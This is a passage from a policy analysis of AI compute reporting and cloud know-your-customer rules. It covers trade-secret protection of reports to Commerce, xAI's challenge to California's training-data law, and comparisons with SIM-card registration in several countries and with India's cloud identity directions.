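In September 2024, Commerce proposed a separate rule that would require American developers to report on themselves. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), it would apply to US persons who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The first threshold is about five times the computation in Kadaka's run, or what nearly 50,000 H100s could do in sixty days. Commerce estimated that no more than fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds.

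Every quarter, each company would email Commerce a notice of its activities, including any planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send the company questions about its training activities, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The company would have thirty days to answer.

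The rule avoided the conflict with the Stored Communications Act because developers would report their own activities. But the advance notice made the rule more commercially sensitive, since a competitor that learned of a training run six months before it began would have time to change its own plans.

Commerce described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. CCIA, a trade association, asked Commerce in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) to collect less, find a safer channel than email, and state explicitly that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that nothing justified quarterly reports, and proposed annual ones. Annual reports would mean fewer documents to steal, but officials might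 not hear of a short training run until long after it had finished.

Supporters wanted companies to report more. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked for an up-to-date overview of companies' safety and security practices every quarter. It also asked that companies disclose unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it. The quarterly overviews would put more of the information that thieves want into Commerce's files.

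Commerce does not appear to have finalized this proposal either. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed one basis for it, but the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to national defense. Commerce used the same power in January 2024 to send AI developers a mandatory survey, and it could do so again without a new rule.

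### Whether officials could release a report

Anyone, including a competitor, can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Lower courts had required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

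Kadaka's chip count would probably meet that test, unless Kadaka had announced the number in a press release. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential, so a developer would be safer if the reporting rule gave that assurance in writing.

Some reports have stronger protection because a specific statute forbids their release. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish survey information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. The September 2024 proposal relied on that protection, so the explicit exemption CCIA requested would have added little. The export-control statute protects license applications, including the lists of remote chip users required by the January 2026 rule, unless the Commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still request the applications.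 IEEPA, the emergency law behind section 7.308, has no comparable provision, so reports under that section would have depended mainly on Exemption 4 for protection.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Offenders can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison. A company cannot sue under the act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing its data. The act does not bar releases authorized by Congress or a valid regulation.

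If officials published a secret anyway, the owner might claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data in order to register its pesticides. The Court divided the data by the law in force when Monsanto submitted it:

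| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 1972 to 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | Openly allowed disclosure of health, safety and environmental data | No |

Reports under the September 2024 proposal would have resembled Monsanto's data from the middle period, because Commerce promised to keep them confidential. Reports under a rule that openly allowed publication would only partly resemble its data from the last period. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted disclosure in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, and an exporter of advanced chips likewise receives a license in return for its information. But a developer generally needs no permission to train a model, so it could argue more strongly that it got nothing in exchange.

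The challenge to Oregon's drug-price law shows how hard it is to win a takings claim over trade secrets before officials have published anything. Manufacturers must report costs, profits and reasons for large price increases, and the state may publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that every such publication would be a taking. The judges noted that a limited disclosure might leave much of a secret's value intact, and that drug companies had long known they worked in a regulated market.

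The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' association, complained that the appeals court's reasoning would prevent drug companies from ever bringing a takings claim. According to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, the Court has asked the federal government whether to hear the appeal. Even a successful takings claim would only bring Kadaka money after its secret had been disclosed.

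### Theft from the government

These laws do not constrain foreign spies. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was then tightening controls on chip exports to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, found that the hackers used a stolen key to forge credentials for Microsoft's email service. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

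Fifteen months later, Commerce proposed that AI developers notify it by email of their planned training runs. CCIA rightly objected to the use of email. Developers would have sent the detailed answers about security later, in whatever form Commerce prescribed, but the first notice would already have revealed what each company was planning.

The 2023 attack shows that capable hackers wanted the Commerce Department's communications and could get them. It is weaker evidence that they could breach a separate, closely guarded database, because they broke into ordinary email. The flaw they exploited was Microsoft's, so the case does not show that secrets are safer with a large cloud provider than with the government.

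A government collection of security plans would still add a new risk, because a thief could use one set of Commerce Department files to learn how fifteen AI companies protected their weights, instead of having to break into several networks. The department could reduce that risk by having inspectors read the plans at each company's office and keep only their conclusions.

### xAI's suit against California

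California requires developers to publish information that some of them consider secret. Under Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, companies offering generative AI to Californians must post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources and size of the datasets and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

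xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that rivals could use the summary to find gaps in their own training data. It gave legal material as an example: many developers use the courts' websites, but one that also found a less obvious source might train a better model. xAI argued that publishing such information would take its property without payment, and that the law also violated the First Amendment and was too vague.

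In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI came closer on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win.

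xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* suggested that the takings claim may be stronger for older models, because their developers could not have known that California would later demand the information. The *Monsanto* decision gives this argument mixed support. Monsanto lost on data it had submitted when the law did not address disclosure, but it had chosen to submit that data, whereas xAI had given California nothing before AB 2013.

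The case is only partly relevant to reports on training runs. Publication destroys a secret, but a confidential report to Commerce leaves the developer's rights intact unless someone releases or steals it. An xAI victory on its takings claim would not settle whether the government may demand confidential reports. Kadaka could also answer Judge Bernal's main criticism more easily than xAI could, because it could point to one specific secret, such as the start date of its next run.

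### How state AI laws treat secrets

A year after AB 2013, California took a different approach in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which concerns the safety of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also covers those models.

| Law | What the developer discloses | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Public summary of training data | None specifically for trade secrets |
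| California SB 53 | Public safety plan; reports to the state on serious incidents and on risks from internal use | Developer may redact the public plan; reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| New York RAISE Act | Public safety plan; incident reports to the state | Developer may redact the public plan |

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its plan must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. Officials may share the confidential reports with other parts of the state government or with federal agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

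SB 53 is a better model than AB 2013 for compute reports because it separates information the public needs from information only officials need. Neither California law requires advance notice of a training run or makes a cloud provider report its customers.

### Providers that build competing models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out AI chips and develop their own AI models. A customer planning a large training run usually has to reserve capacity in advance, so a competitor's cloud business may learn of the plan long before the public does. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that partnerships with AI developers could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

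Cloud contracts usually let the provider use a customer's content only to run the service or obey the law. Google also promises not to train its models on cloud customers' data without permission. These terms protect Kadaka's code, training data and weights. They may protect its training plans less, because the number of chips and the hours of use appear in billing records, which contracts often treat separately from content. A customer spending tens of millions of dollars can negotiate stricter confidentiality terms, but a small company has little bargaining power.

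Providers can also restrict which employees see customer records, but these restrictions can fail. In 2020, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon employees had used individual sellers' data to develop the company's own competing products, despite a company policy against it. Amazon promised the European Commission in 2022 that it would stop using sellers' non-public data to compete with them. That case involved Amazon's retail business, not its cloud business, and there appears to be no public case of a cloud provider using a customer's training plans against it.

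The conflict exists without any screening rule, but a badly designed rule could make it worse. Section 7.308 would have done so by sending Kadaka's training and security details to the government through its provider. Letting Kadaka send them directly would be safer. The November 2026 chip rule creates a similar risk if data centers give Nvidia customer lists and not just totals, because Nvidia develops AI models as well as chips.

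Congress dealt with the same conflict in telecommunications. A phone company that receives confidential information from a competitor in order to provide a service may use the information only for that purpose, not for its own marketing. A cloud screening rule could restrict customer information in the same way and require the provider to log which employees opened each file. Kadaka would still have to trust the provider's logs, but an investigator could check them.

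### How much is secret already

Supporters of reporting can fairly say that providers already know the size and dates of a customer's training run, so reporting those facts would reveal little new to the provider. But the government would receive a new copy of the information, so the concern about disclosure to the government remains.

Regulators also routinely handle valuable secrets. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration receive companies' product formulas and manufacturing details. In Oregon, drug manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims in their reports by December 2023, according to figures the Ninth Circuit attributed to their association. The state had not published any of the claimed secrets when the court ruled in August 2025. But secrets that officials do not disclose can still be stolen. In 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took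 documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online.

Developers already disclose some of this information. Meta voluntarily published how many chips (up to 16,000 H100s), how much computation (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) and how much text it used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the data summaries that AB 2013 requires, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Even xAI published a short disclosure, which it said contained no trade secrets. But OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to publish GPT-4's architecture, hardware, training compute or data.

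Meta also published its figures with the finished model, when competitors could no longer act on the dates. Kadaka would lose little if officials learned the size of its run after the model was finished. Six months before the run began, the same figures could help a rival decide what to build, so a government that wants them early needs a specific reason and better security than email. The location of Kadaka's weights stays sensitive even after release, for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

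## Compulsory identification for SIM cards, and for cloud customers in India

Critics of cloud screening predict that customer files will leak, that officials will find new uses for them, and that criminals will evade the checks while people without identity documents lose access. Most governments have required identification from people who buy SIM cards, which connect phones to a mobile network, and India has also required cloud providers to identify their customers since 2022. Several of the problems critics predict have occurred with SIM registration, although a cloud rule limited to companies that rent thousands of computing chips would avoid some of the harm.

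### How SIM registration works

Mobile operators normally collect a name and address from customers on monthly contracts for billing. They have no commercial reason to ask prepaid customers, who pay in advance, but registration laws require operators to identify them too. Prepaid customers held 72 percent of mobile subscriptions at the end of 2020, according to *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. GSMA puts the number of governments with registration laws at about 160. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* counted 157 in early 2021. The Mexican magazine Selecciones gave a figure of 166 in 2026, but the origin of that figure is unclear.

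A SIM card buyer typically gives a name, address and national identification number and shows proof of identity, according to GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020*. In some countries the operator stores these details and hands them over when officials ask. In others it sends every registration to the government, or checks the buyer's details against a government database. Just over 35 countries also require biometrics, such as fingerprints or a face scan, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*. Operators normally disconnect existing customers who miss the registration deadline.

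### Whether registration reduces crime

Governments usually justify registration as a way to fight crime and terrorism. GSMA (2013) found no evidence that it reduces crime, and reached the same conclusion in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016). According to Privacy International, the European Commission asked EU countries for evidence of benefits in 2012 and concluded that there were none for criminal investigations. In an article on Tanzania, ENACT (2020), a research program on organized crime in Africa, found no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime or improves law enforcement.

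These statements are weaker than they sound. GSMA's members pay for registration and lose customers because of it, so the association has an incentive to doubt its value. A lack of evidence that registration works also does not show that it fails. A convincing study would compare places that introduced registration at different times, using reliable crime figures, and would separate its effect from that of other security measures. No such study appears to exist, and one would be hard to carry out because countries usually register everyone at once, often when crime is already rising.

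Nigeria's government made people link their SIM cards to national identity numbers, partly to stop kidnappers from using anonymous phones. HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria's Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage* cites a later national survey that estimated households had paid 2.23 trillion naira in ransoms in one year. Kidnapping remained common, but the survey doesn't show how common it would have been without registration. A security expert told HumAngle that the agencies had failed to use the data they had. If so, Nigeria never properly tested the policy.

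German officials use their register heavily. Automated searches covered 26.62 million customer records in 2008 and 34.83 million in 2015. Investigators seem to find the register convenient, but one search can return many records, and the totals do not show how many cases it helped solve.

Cloud customer records could help investigators trace the customers of foreign resellers, as the US Commerce Department wanted, even if screening never deterred an attack. The names in the records would have to be real.

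### Lost access, false names and leaks

About a billion people may lack formal identification, according to a GSMA estimate in TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*, and the problem particularly affects women and girls. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* warns that registration can exclude poor people and undocumented migrants. The effect is greatest in Africa, where 94 percent of subscriptions are prepaid.

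People who have identity documents can still lose service. When Nigerian operators blocked unverified lines in 2024, some customers were cut off because a detail in their phone account, such as the spelling of their name, did not match their national identity record (Biometric Update's *SIMs not registered verified with digital IDs in Nigeria blocked*). They had to visit the operator in person to correct the error.

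Criminals can get around registration by buying a card that someone else has registered, using a stolen or foreign one, or paying a shop assistant to enter false details. GSMA warns that registration can create an underground market in such cards. German operators at first did not have to check identity documents, and the register contained false entries. The government tightened the law in 2016. The phone market is therefore a close precedent for ITIF's prediction that the worst actors would buy verified cloud accounts, although nobody has measured how often criminals buy registered SIM cards.

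The fear of leaks has the clearest support. Privacy International's timeline includes a leak of 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registrations. The number is several times the country's population because many people have registered more than one card.

Governments have also used registers for purposes beyond the original one. The Express Tribune's *SIM verification policy will do little to curb terrorism* (2015) reported that Pakistan made over 100 million people verify their SIM cards with fingerprints after the Taliban killed more than 130 students at a school in Peshawar. In April 2024 the Pakistani tax authority ordered operators to block the phones of about 500,000 people who had not filed tax returns. The authority could do this because each phone number was already linked to a national identity number.

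Mauritius withdrew its SIM-card registration rules in December 2024 and ordered operators to delete the photographs they had stored, according to Comparitech.

### Mexico's three registers

Mexico has introduced compulsory registration three times. It began the first register in 2009, mainly to combat kidnapping and telephone extortion. People could register by text message with a name and a population-registry number, so it was easy to use someone else's. Congress repealed the law three years later.

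The software company Cerillion writes in *From anonymity to accountability* that extortion rose by 40 percent while the register was in force, and that criminals used as many as 18 SIM cards in one scheme. The increase counts against the claim that the register solved the problem, but it is poor evidence that registration made extortion worse, because drug-related violence was also growing quickly in those years. Cerillion says the register was repealed because it neither ensured that the data was genuine nor prevented crime.

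In 2021 Mexico's Congress tried to fix the problem of false names with biometrics. A new national register, PANAUT, would have recorded each user's name, address, population-registry number and biometric data, along with the time of purchase and type of contract, according to the university Tec de Monterrey. The country's data-protection authority and opposition senators challenged it, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court struck it down before it began operating. The judges held that collecting this data from every phone user was disproportionate because the government had less intrusive ways to investigate crime.

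President Claudia Sheinbaum's government proposed another register in February 2025. It would have been run by a federal agency, although the court had rejected a system of this kind, as Reforma's *Quiere CSP revivir padrón móvil que tumbó la Corte* (2025) pointed out. The scheme that began on 9 January 2026 leaves the data with phone companies. According to Jalisco TV, they may keep only:

- the customer's name and population-registry or tax number
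- the phone number
- the type of identity document
- the source and result of the identity check.

The law firm ECIJA (2026) explains that companies may use biometrics only to check a remote applicant in real time. Customers can also look up which numbers are registered in their name and remove any they don't recognize, which gives them some protection against identity theft.

These limits make the 2026 scheme less intrusive than PANAUT. The Global Network Initiative's *La ampliación de la vigilancia estatal* still found the scheme similar to the register the court had struck down. The paper noted that new laws also require phone companies to keep call and internet metadata for two years and to give officials location data. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Once every line has a verified owner, officials can attach a name to each of those records.

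On 10 January, a day after registration began under the new scheme, specialists reported a flaw in the website of Telcel, Mexico's largest mobile operator. Anyone who entered a phone number could see the customer's full name, population-registry number, tax number and email address, according to El Cronista's *Carlos Slim en peligro*. Telcel admitted to a technical vulnerability and the government opened an investigation, according to Energy21's *Telcel admite vulnerabilidad en registro telefónico*. The digital-rights group R3D asked the authorities to suspend registration, Vocero reported. Leaving files with companies instead of the government did not prevent the leak, because the flaw was in Telcel's own registration website.

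Registration has also taken longer than planned. The regulator told operators to suspend unregistered lines from 1 July. A suspended line can make only emergency and public-information calls. In June the regulator extended the deadline, acknowledging slow progress (Diario de Yucatán's *CRT anuncia prórroga para el registro de líneas telefónicas en México* (2026)). By late November customers had registered 104.1 million of the 119 million lines the regulator expected, according to Cuarto Poder's *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre* (2026). Market analysts had counted 157.1 million active lines in mid-2026, so the share still unregistered could be much larger, unless the two totals measure different things.

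The Supreme Court has not decided whether the 2026 scheme is constitutional. In October it ruled only that specialized telecommunications judges should hear the lawsuits against the scheme. Three justices dissented, arguing that the cases belonged with ordinary judges because they concerned personal data (Castillo, *SCJN 'le saca la vuelta' a amparos de celulares*, 2026). In November the court upheld the two-year retention of metadata, stressing that officials need a judge's permission to see it except in urgent cases (El Punto Crítico, *Avala SCJN conservación de registros telefónicos por dos años*, 2026).

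Mexico's history gives critics of cloud screening reason to expect that a rejected register will return. It also suggests that a court challenge can make the next version less intrusive, since the 2026 rules omit the central biometric database that the judges had rejected.

### Breyer v. Germany

Since 2004, Germany has required phone companies to record prepaid customers' details. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, who campaigned against surveillance, argued that the law treated everyone as a potential suspect. They lost most of their case in Germany's Constitutional Court in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020).

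The law covered each customer's phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date. Companies had to keep these records for one to two years after the contract ended, until the end of the following calendar year. Police, intelligence agencies and other listed authorities could search the records automatically through the telecommunications regulator. Some officials could also send a written request to the phone company.

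The majority accepted that storing the data interfered with private life, so Germany had to justify it. The Breyers argued that criminals could use false names or other people's cards. The judges replied that a law can be useful even if some people evade it, and that registration made investigations faster and simpler. They did not require Germany to prove that crime had fallen.

The majority considered the interference limited because a name and address do not show whom a person called, when, or from where. They therefore distinguished it from the mass storage of call and location records, which the EU's Court of Justice had rejected.

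Finally, the judges examined the safeguards. Under German law, one provision must allow the company or regulator to release the data, and another must allow the authority to request it. Officials could request only data they needed and had to delete any they did not need. The regulator logged each automated search, and independent data-protection authorities could inspect the logs. Only 15 of the 34 European countries surveyed required companies to store such data, and the court took this lack of consensus as a reason to give Germany some freedom to choose.

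Judge Carlo Ranzoni dissented. He agreed that names and addresses were not sensitive in themselves, but thought they gave access to other data that was sensitive. An investigator who already has a list of calls can use the register to find out who made them.

Ranzoni was more troubled by the weak safeguards. An authority did not have to give reasons for a search, so the regulator would almost never have grounds to question it. No judge had to approve the search, and nobody told the customer. Officials could also search with incomplete names, which returned records on people whose only connection to the case was a similar name. He thought it unrealistic to expect the data-protection authorities to review some 35 million records a year.

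The legal scholar Vermeulen (2020) defended the outcome against the dissent, while Breyer, in *No right to anonymous communications?*, called the ruling a black day for whistleblowers and political activists. The court did not decide whether people have a right to communicate anonymously, because it examined the case only under the right to private life. The majority argued persuasively that the register reveals little on its own. Ranzoni had the better argument on oversight, since a rule against unnecessary searches does little if nobody checks whether the searches were necessary.

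The ruling partly supports a cloud identity file. A record of the names and addresses of Kadaka Labs' founders would resemble the German register, and two years is close to the retention period the court accepted. American investigators would also need a subpoena or court order, whereas German authorities can search automatically. But the 2024 US proposal added a log of when and from where each customer connected, and the majority accepted the German register partly because it contained no such data.

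### India's rules for cloud and VPN providers

India has applied compulsory identification directly to cloud customers. On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, issued *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). It explained that providers often lacked the information it needed to analyze cyberattacks. Data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and VPN services must now record seven kinds of information about each customer:

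- validated name
- dates of hire
- internet addresses the customer received or uses
- email address, internet address and time at sign-up
- purpose of hiring the service
- validated address and telephone numbers
- ownership pattern.

They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

| | India's 2022 directions | 2024 US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on file | All | Foreign customers |
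| Minimum compute | None | None for identity checks |
| Purpose of the rental | Recorded | Not recorded |
| Owners | "Ownership pattern", with no minimum share | Those with at least 25 percent or substantial control |
| Payment details | Not listed | Recorded |
| Retention after the customer leaves | Five years or more | Two years |
| Routine reports on AI training | None | Certain large runs by foreign customers |

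If Kadaka rented its chips in Mumbai, it would have to tell the provider what it was using them for. The provider's records would then show that a small Estonian company had trained a language model, and when. India's rule does not require the provider to report this to the government, but it creates a record of business plans that the US identity program would not.

Almost every company with computers in India must also keep logs of its systems for 180 days and give them to CERT-In when it reports a cyberattack or when the agency orders it to. CERT-In can also order a provider to supply other information, in nearly real time if necessary, to respond to or prevent an attack. The directions do not mention a judge's approval. A provider that refused originally faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, or both, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Impact Of New CERT Guidelines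 On VPN Service Providers & Users*. Parliament raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees in 2023.

CERT-In did not define "validated". It listed acceptable identity documents, including passports and voter cards, but only for cryptocurrency businesses. Cloud providers had to decide for themselves how much proof was enough, a problem that critics of the US proposal also raised.

CERT-In published answers to common questions in May 2022. The agency limited the VPN rules to services for the general public, which excluded the private networks that companies run for their staff. IMR Media's *CERT-In has issued new norms for cybersecurity and VPN records* had reported that this change was likely. The agency was less clear about where to keep logs. According to Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, CERT-In suggested in one answer that a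 company could store logs abroad if it could produce them within a reasonable time, but in another told foreign providers to store them in India. CERT-In later gave providers until 25 September 2022 to begin validating customers' details.

Several VPN companies removed their servers from India instead, and India did not obtain their customer records. These companies' customers pay for privacy, and many of the companies promise not to record what users do. ExpressVPN removed its servers in June 2022, Surfshark and NordVPN soon did the same, and Proton VPN followed in September. Some continued to offer Indian internet addresses through machines in other countries, so Indian customers could still use their services.

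The large cloud providers stayed in India despite the directions. In late 2025 Google announced that it would invest about $15 billion there, and Microsoft $17.5 billion, with much of the money going to data centers, though they might have invested more without the rules. The American trade associations' warning that customers will move abroad therefore seems most plausible for services that sell anonymity, and less plausible for companies that need large data centers in a particular market.

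SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022, with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group. The company argued that CERT-In had exceeded its powers and violated customers' privacy. The court does not appear to have issued a final ruling.

There is little public evidence of how officials have used the records. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after government orders, which the news site TechCrunch linked to the 2022 rules. The removals suggest some enforcement against VPN companies, but do not show whether the records have helped to solve cyberattacks. The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, questioned how keeping VPN records for five years would improve cybersecurity, and CERT-In does not appear to have published figures showing whether it does.

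There is also no well-documented case of officials misusing the files or of hackers stealing them from a cloud provider. This is little reassurance, because outsiders have few ways to learn of such incidents. In November 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from India's freedom-of-information law, except for requests about corruption or human-rights violations.

### How far the comparison with SIM cards holds

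SIM registers mainly contain data about individuals, but most customers that rent thousands of AI chips are companies. Mexico's scheme shows that a government can ask companies for less personal information. According to the law firm CCN (2026), an operator may record a company's name, tax number and phone number, the source it consulted, and the result of checking its representative's identity document. A similar entry for Kadaka would identify the company without storing the founders' home addresses.

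Errors are also easier to correct when there are fewer customers. If 1 percent of Mexico's 104 million registrations contained an error, the owners of more than a million lines might have to queue at a shop to keep their service. The same error rate among 500 large chip customers would affect five, and a provider could telephone them all. Officials could examine each large customer individually, which may make a small register more useful than the huge ones that Nigeria's security agencies struggled to use.

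Losing a phone can cut someone off from work, family and banking. Kadaka would be seriously harmed if it lost access to 4,000 AI chips, but its founders' daily lives would not be affected in the same way. The founders would also probably have the registration papers a provider asked for. The evidence on exclusion from SIM registration therefore has little bearing on a rule that covers only large chip rentals.

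It is much more relevant to rules with no minimum, such as India's directions or the identity program in the 2024 US proposal. A local newspaper, a charity or a student may need a small server to publish anything. Some of these customers lack a registered company or the right documents. A provider facing heavy penalties has little reason to spend time on a customer who pays five dollars a month.

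Evasion would also work differently. A criminal can buy a registered SIM card for a few dollars and throw it away. Renting 760 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November 2026 chip rule, for sixty days would cost about $2.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A payment of that size leaves more evidence, and a provider can afford to check the customer thoroughly. But a customer with that much money can also afford a shell company and a lawyer to prepare its papers, so banks are the best comparison for this kind of evasion, not SIM cards.

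Leaks remain a problem even with a small register. A leak would expose fewer people than in Indonesia, but the purpose and dates of a large training run would be more valuable to a thief than a phone number.

Pakistan's experience is also relevant to large customers. To use the SIM register against people, the tax authority needed only a reliable link between a person and an account, and the power to make companies cut the account off, without reading anyone's messages. A cloud identity file would provide the same link for AI developers, so a government with the power to block accounts could use it to punish a company for unpaid taxes or political opposition as well as for a cyberattack.

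## Legal limits on what providers collect and report

An identity file links a person to an account. The harm this link can do depends on what else the file contains, who can open it and when the provider deletes it. Both critics and supporters of cloud screening have proposed limits. Some want providers to keep less information in each file, some want them to check only the largest customers, and many in the industry would rather monitor accounts for abuse than identify their owners.

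### Smaller files, opened by legal process

CDT would keep Commerce's identity program but have providers store less. Commerce would publish a list of the evidence that proves a customer is a US person, and providers would destroy the documents promptly after checking them. The list would also reduce the pressure that penalties put on providers to collect more than they need, since a provider that knows which evidence is enough has little reason to ask for more.

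For foreigners, CDT wanted fewer fields and a shorter retention period, but it did not say which fields or how long. The connection log is the obvious candidate for either change, because it can show where someone was over two years. It may also be the most useful record to an investigator, because a hacker can invent a name and address, but the log records where each connection came from, even if that is only a machine rented to hide the hacker's location. Commerce could compromise by requiring providers to keep names for two years but delete log entries after 90 days, the maximum BSA proposed for identity records.

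CDT would have providers disclose customer information only in response to subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. Officials could still get a suspect's file, but would lose early notice of training runs by customers they had no reason to suspect.

Dropping the AI reports in section 7.308 would still leave some routine disclosure. In the annual certification form that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, providers would also describe foreign accounts whose holders they could not verify, including when each account was opened and any other available information on its nature. If those details identified particular customers, they could raise the same problem under the Stored Communications Act. CDT's letter did not discuss the form. Commerce could avoid the problem by asking only for the number of unverified accounts.

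### Checking only the largest customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim suggested starting checks at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, an amount estimated to cost $50 million. Customers usually negotiate orders of that size with a provider's sales staff, so the provider could check them before they start using the chips. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider could warn them at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

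The scheme would affect few customers but could collect more about each. Egan and Heim's possible requirements for owners and key staff include date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. Commerce left identification numbers out of its 2024 proposal because it considered verifying them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Limiting collection therefore requires a short list of fields as well as a threshold.

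Providers would report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile that the government writes. Some of the suggested criteria are narrow, such as appearing on a sanctions list. Others describe lawful conduct, such as asking for far more compute than today's leading models need, or having a director currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. If one of Kadaka's founders held a visiting post at a university in Shanghai, the provider might have to report the company. Like the reports in section 7.308, these would need a new exception in the Stored Communications Act.

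Heim and colleagues divide the provider's work into four roles: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by withdrawing access to chips. Record keeping mostly uses data the provider already has. Verification is more intrusive because the provider must compare a customer's activity with its declared plans. They suggest occasional checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. They reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data.

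Governments could receive anonymous totals showing trends in compute use. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers report usage measurements only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For a very large run, a provider could withhold the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The provider itself would then disclose nothing, which fits the Stored Communications Act much better than reporting the run would. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose reports to the customer's own government, which could share some of the information with the U.S. government. Germany and the United States already handle bank data on American taxpayers in a similar way.

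These schemes work less well for a developer that owns its data centers, because the company would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs or direct inspections for these companies. Without such measures, a company like Kadaka, which has to rent, would face closer scrutiny than some of its largest competitors.

US policy moved partly toward these proposals in 2026. The November chip rule combines a compute threshold with a check on where customers are based, but it measures the capacity rented at a given time, while Egan and Heim would measure the total computation a customer had used. Microsoft has also renewed its call for screening AI developers, an idea it proposed before Egan and Heim wrote their paper.

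### Monitoring accounts instead of identifying customers

Under section 7.306 of the 2024 proposal, a provider that ran an abuse-deterrence program could ask Commerce to exempt it from the identity program. The provider would list warning signs, such as unusual account activity or a complaint from a victim, and watch for them. It could respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. The exemption would not cover the AI reports, so an exempt provider would still have to report a qualifying run by Kadaka and name the company.

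SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred such programs to identity checks. BSA asked the Commerce Department to improve the exemption, and CCIA (2024) said the process for getting one had "serious defects." The i2Coalition (2024) wanted the industry to review model programs before any rule took effect.

In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, urged Commerce to make abuse deterrence the normal way to comply and identity checks the alternative. It asked for time to set up a deterrence program, a list of what the program must contain, and a fair procedure before Commerce revoked an exemption. The procedure also matters for privacy because Commerce could have revoked an exemption at any time, leaving a provider with no identity program in violation. A cautious provider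 might therefore have collected identities anyway.

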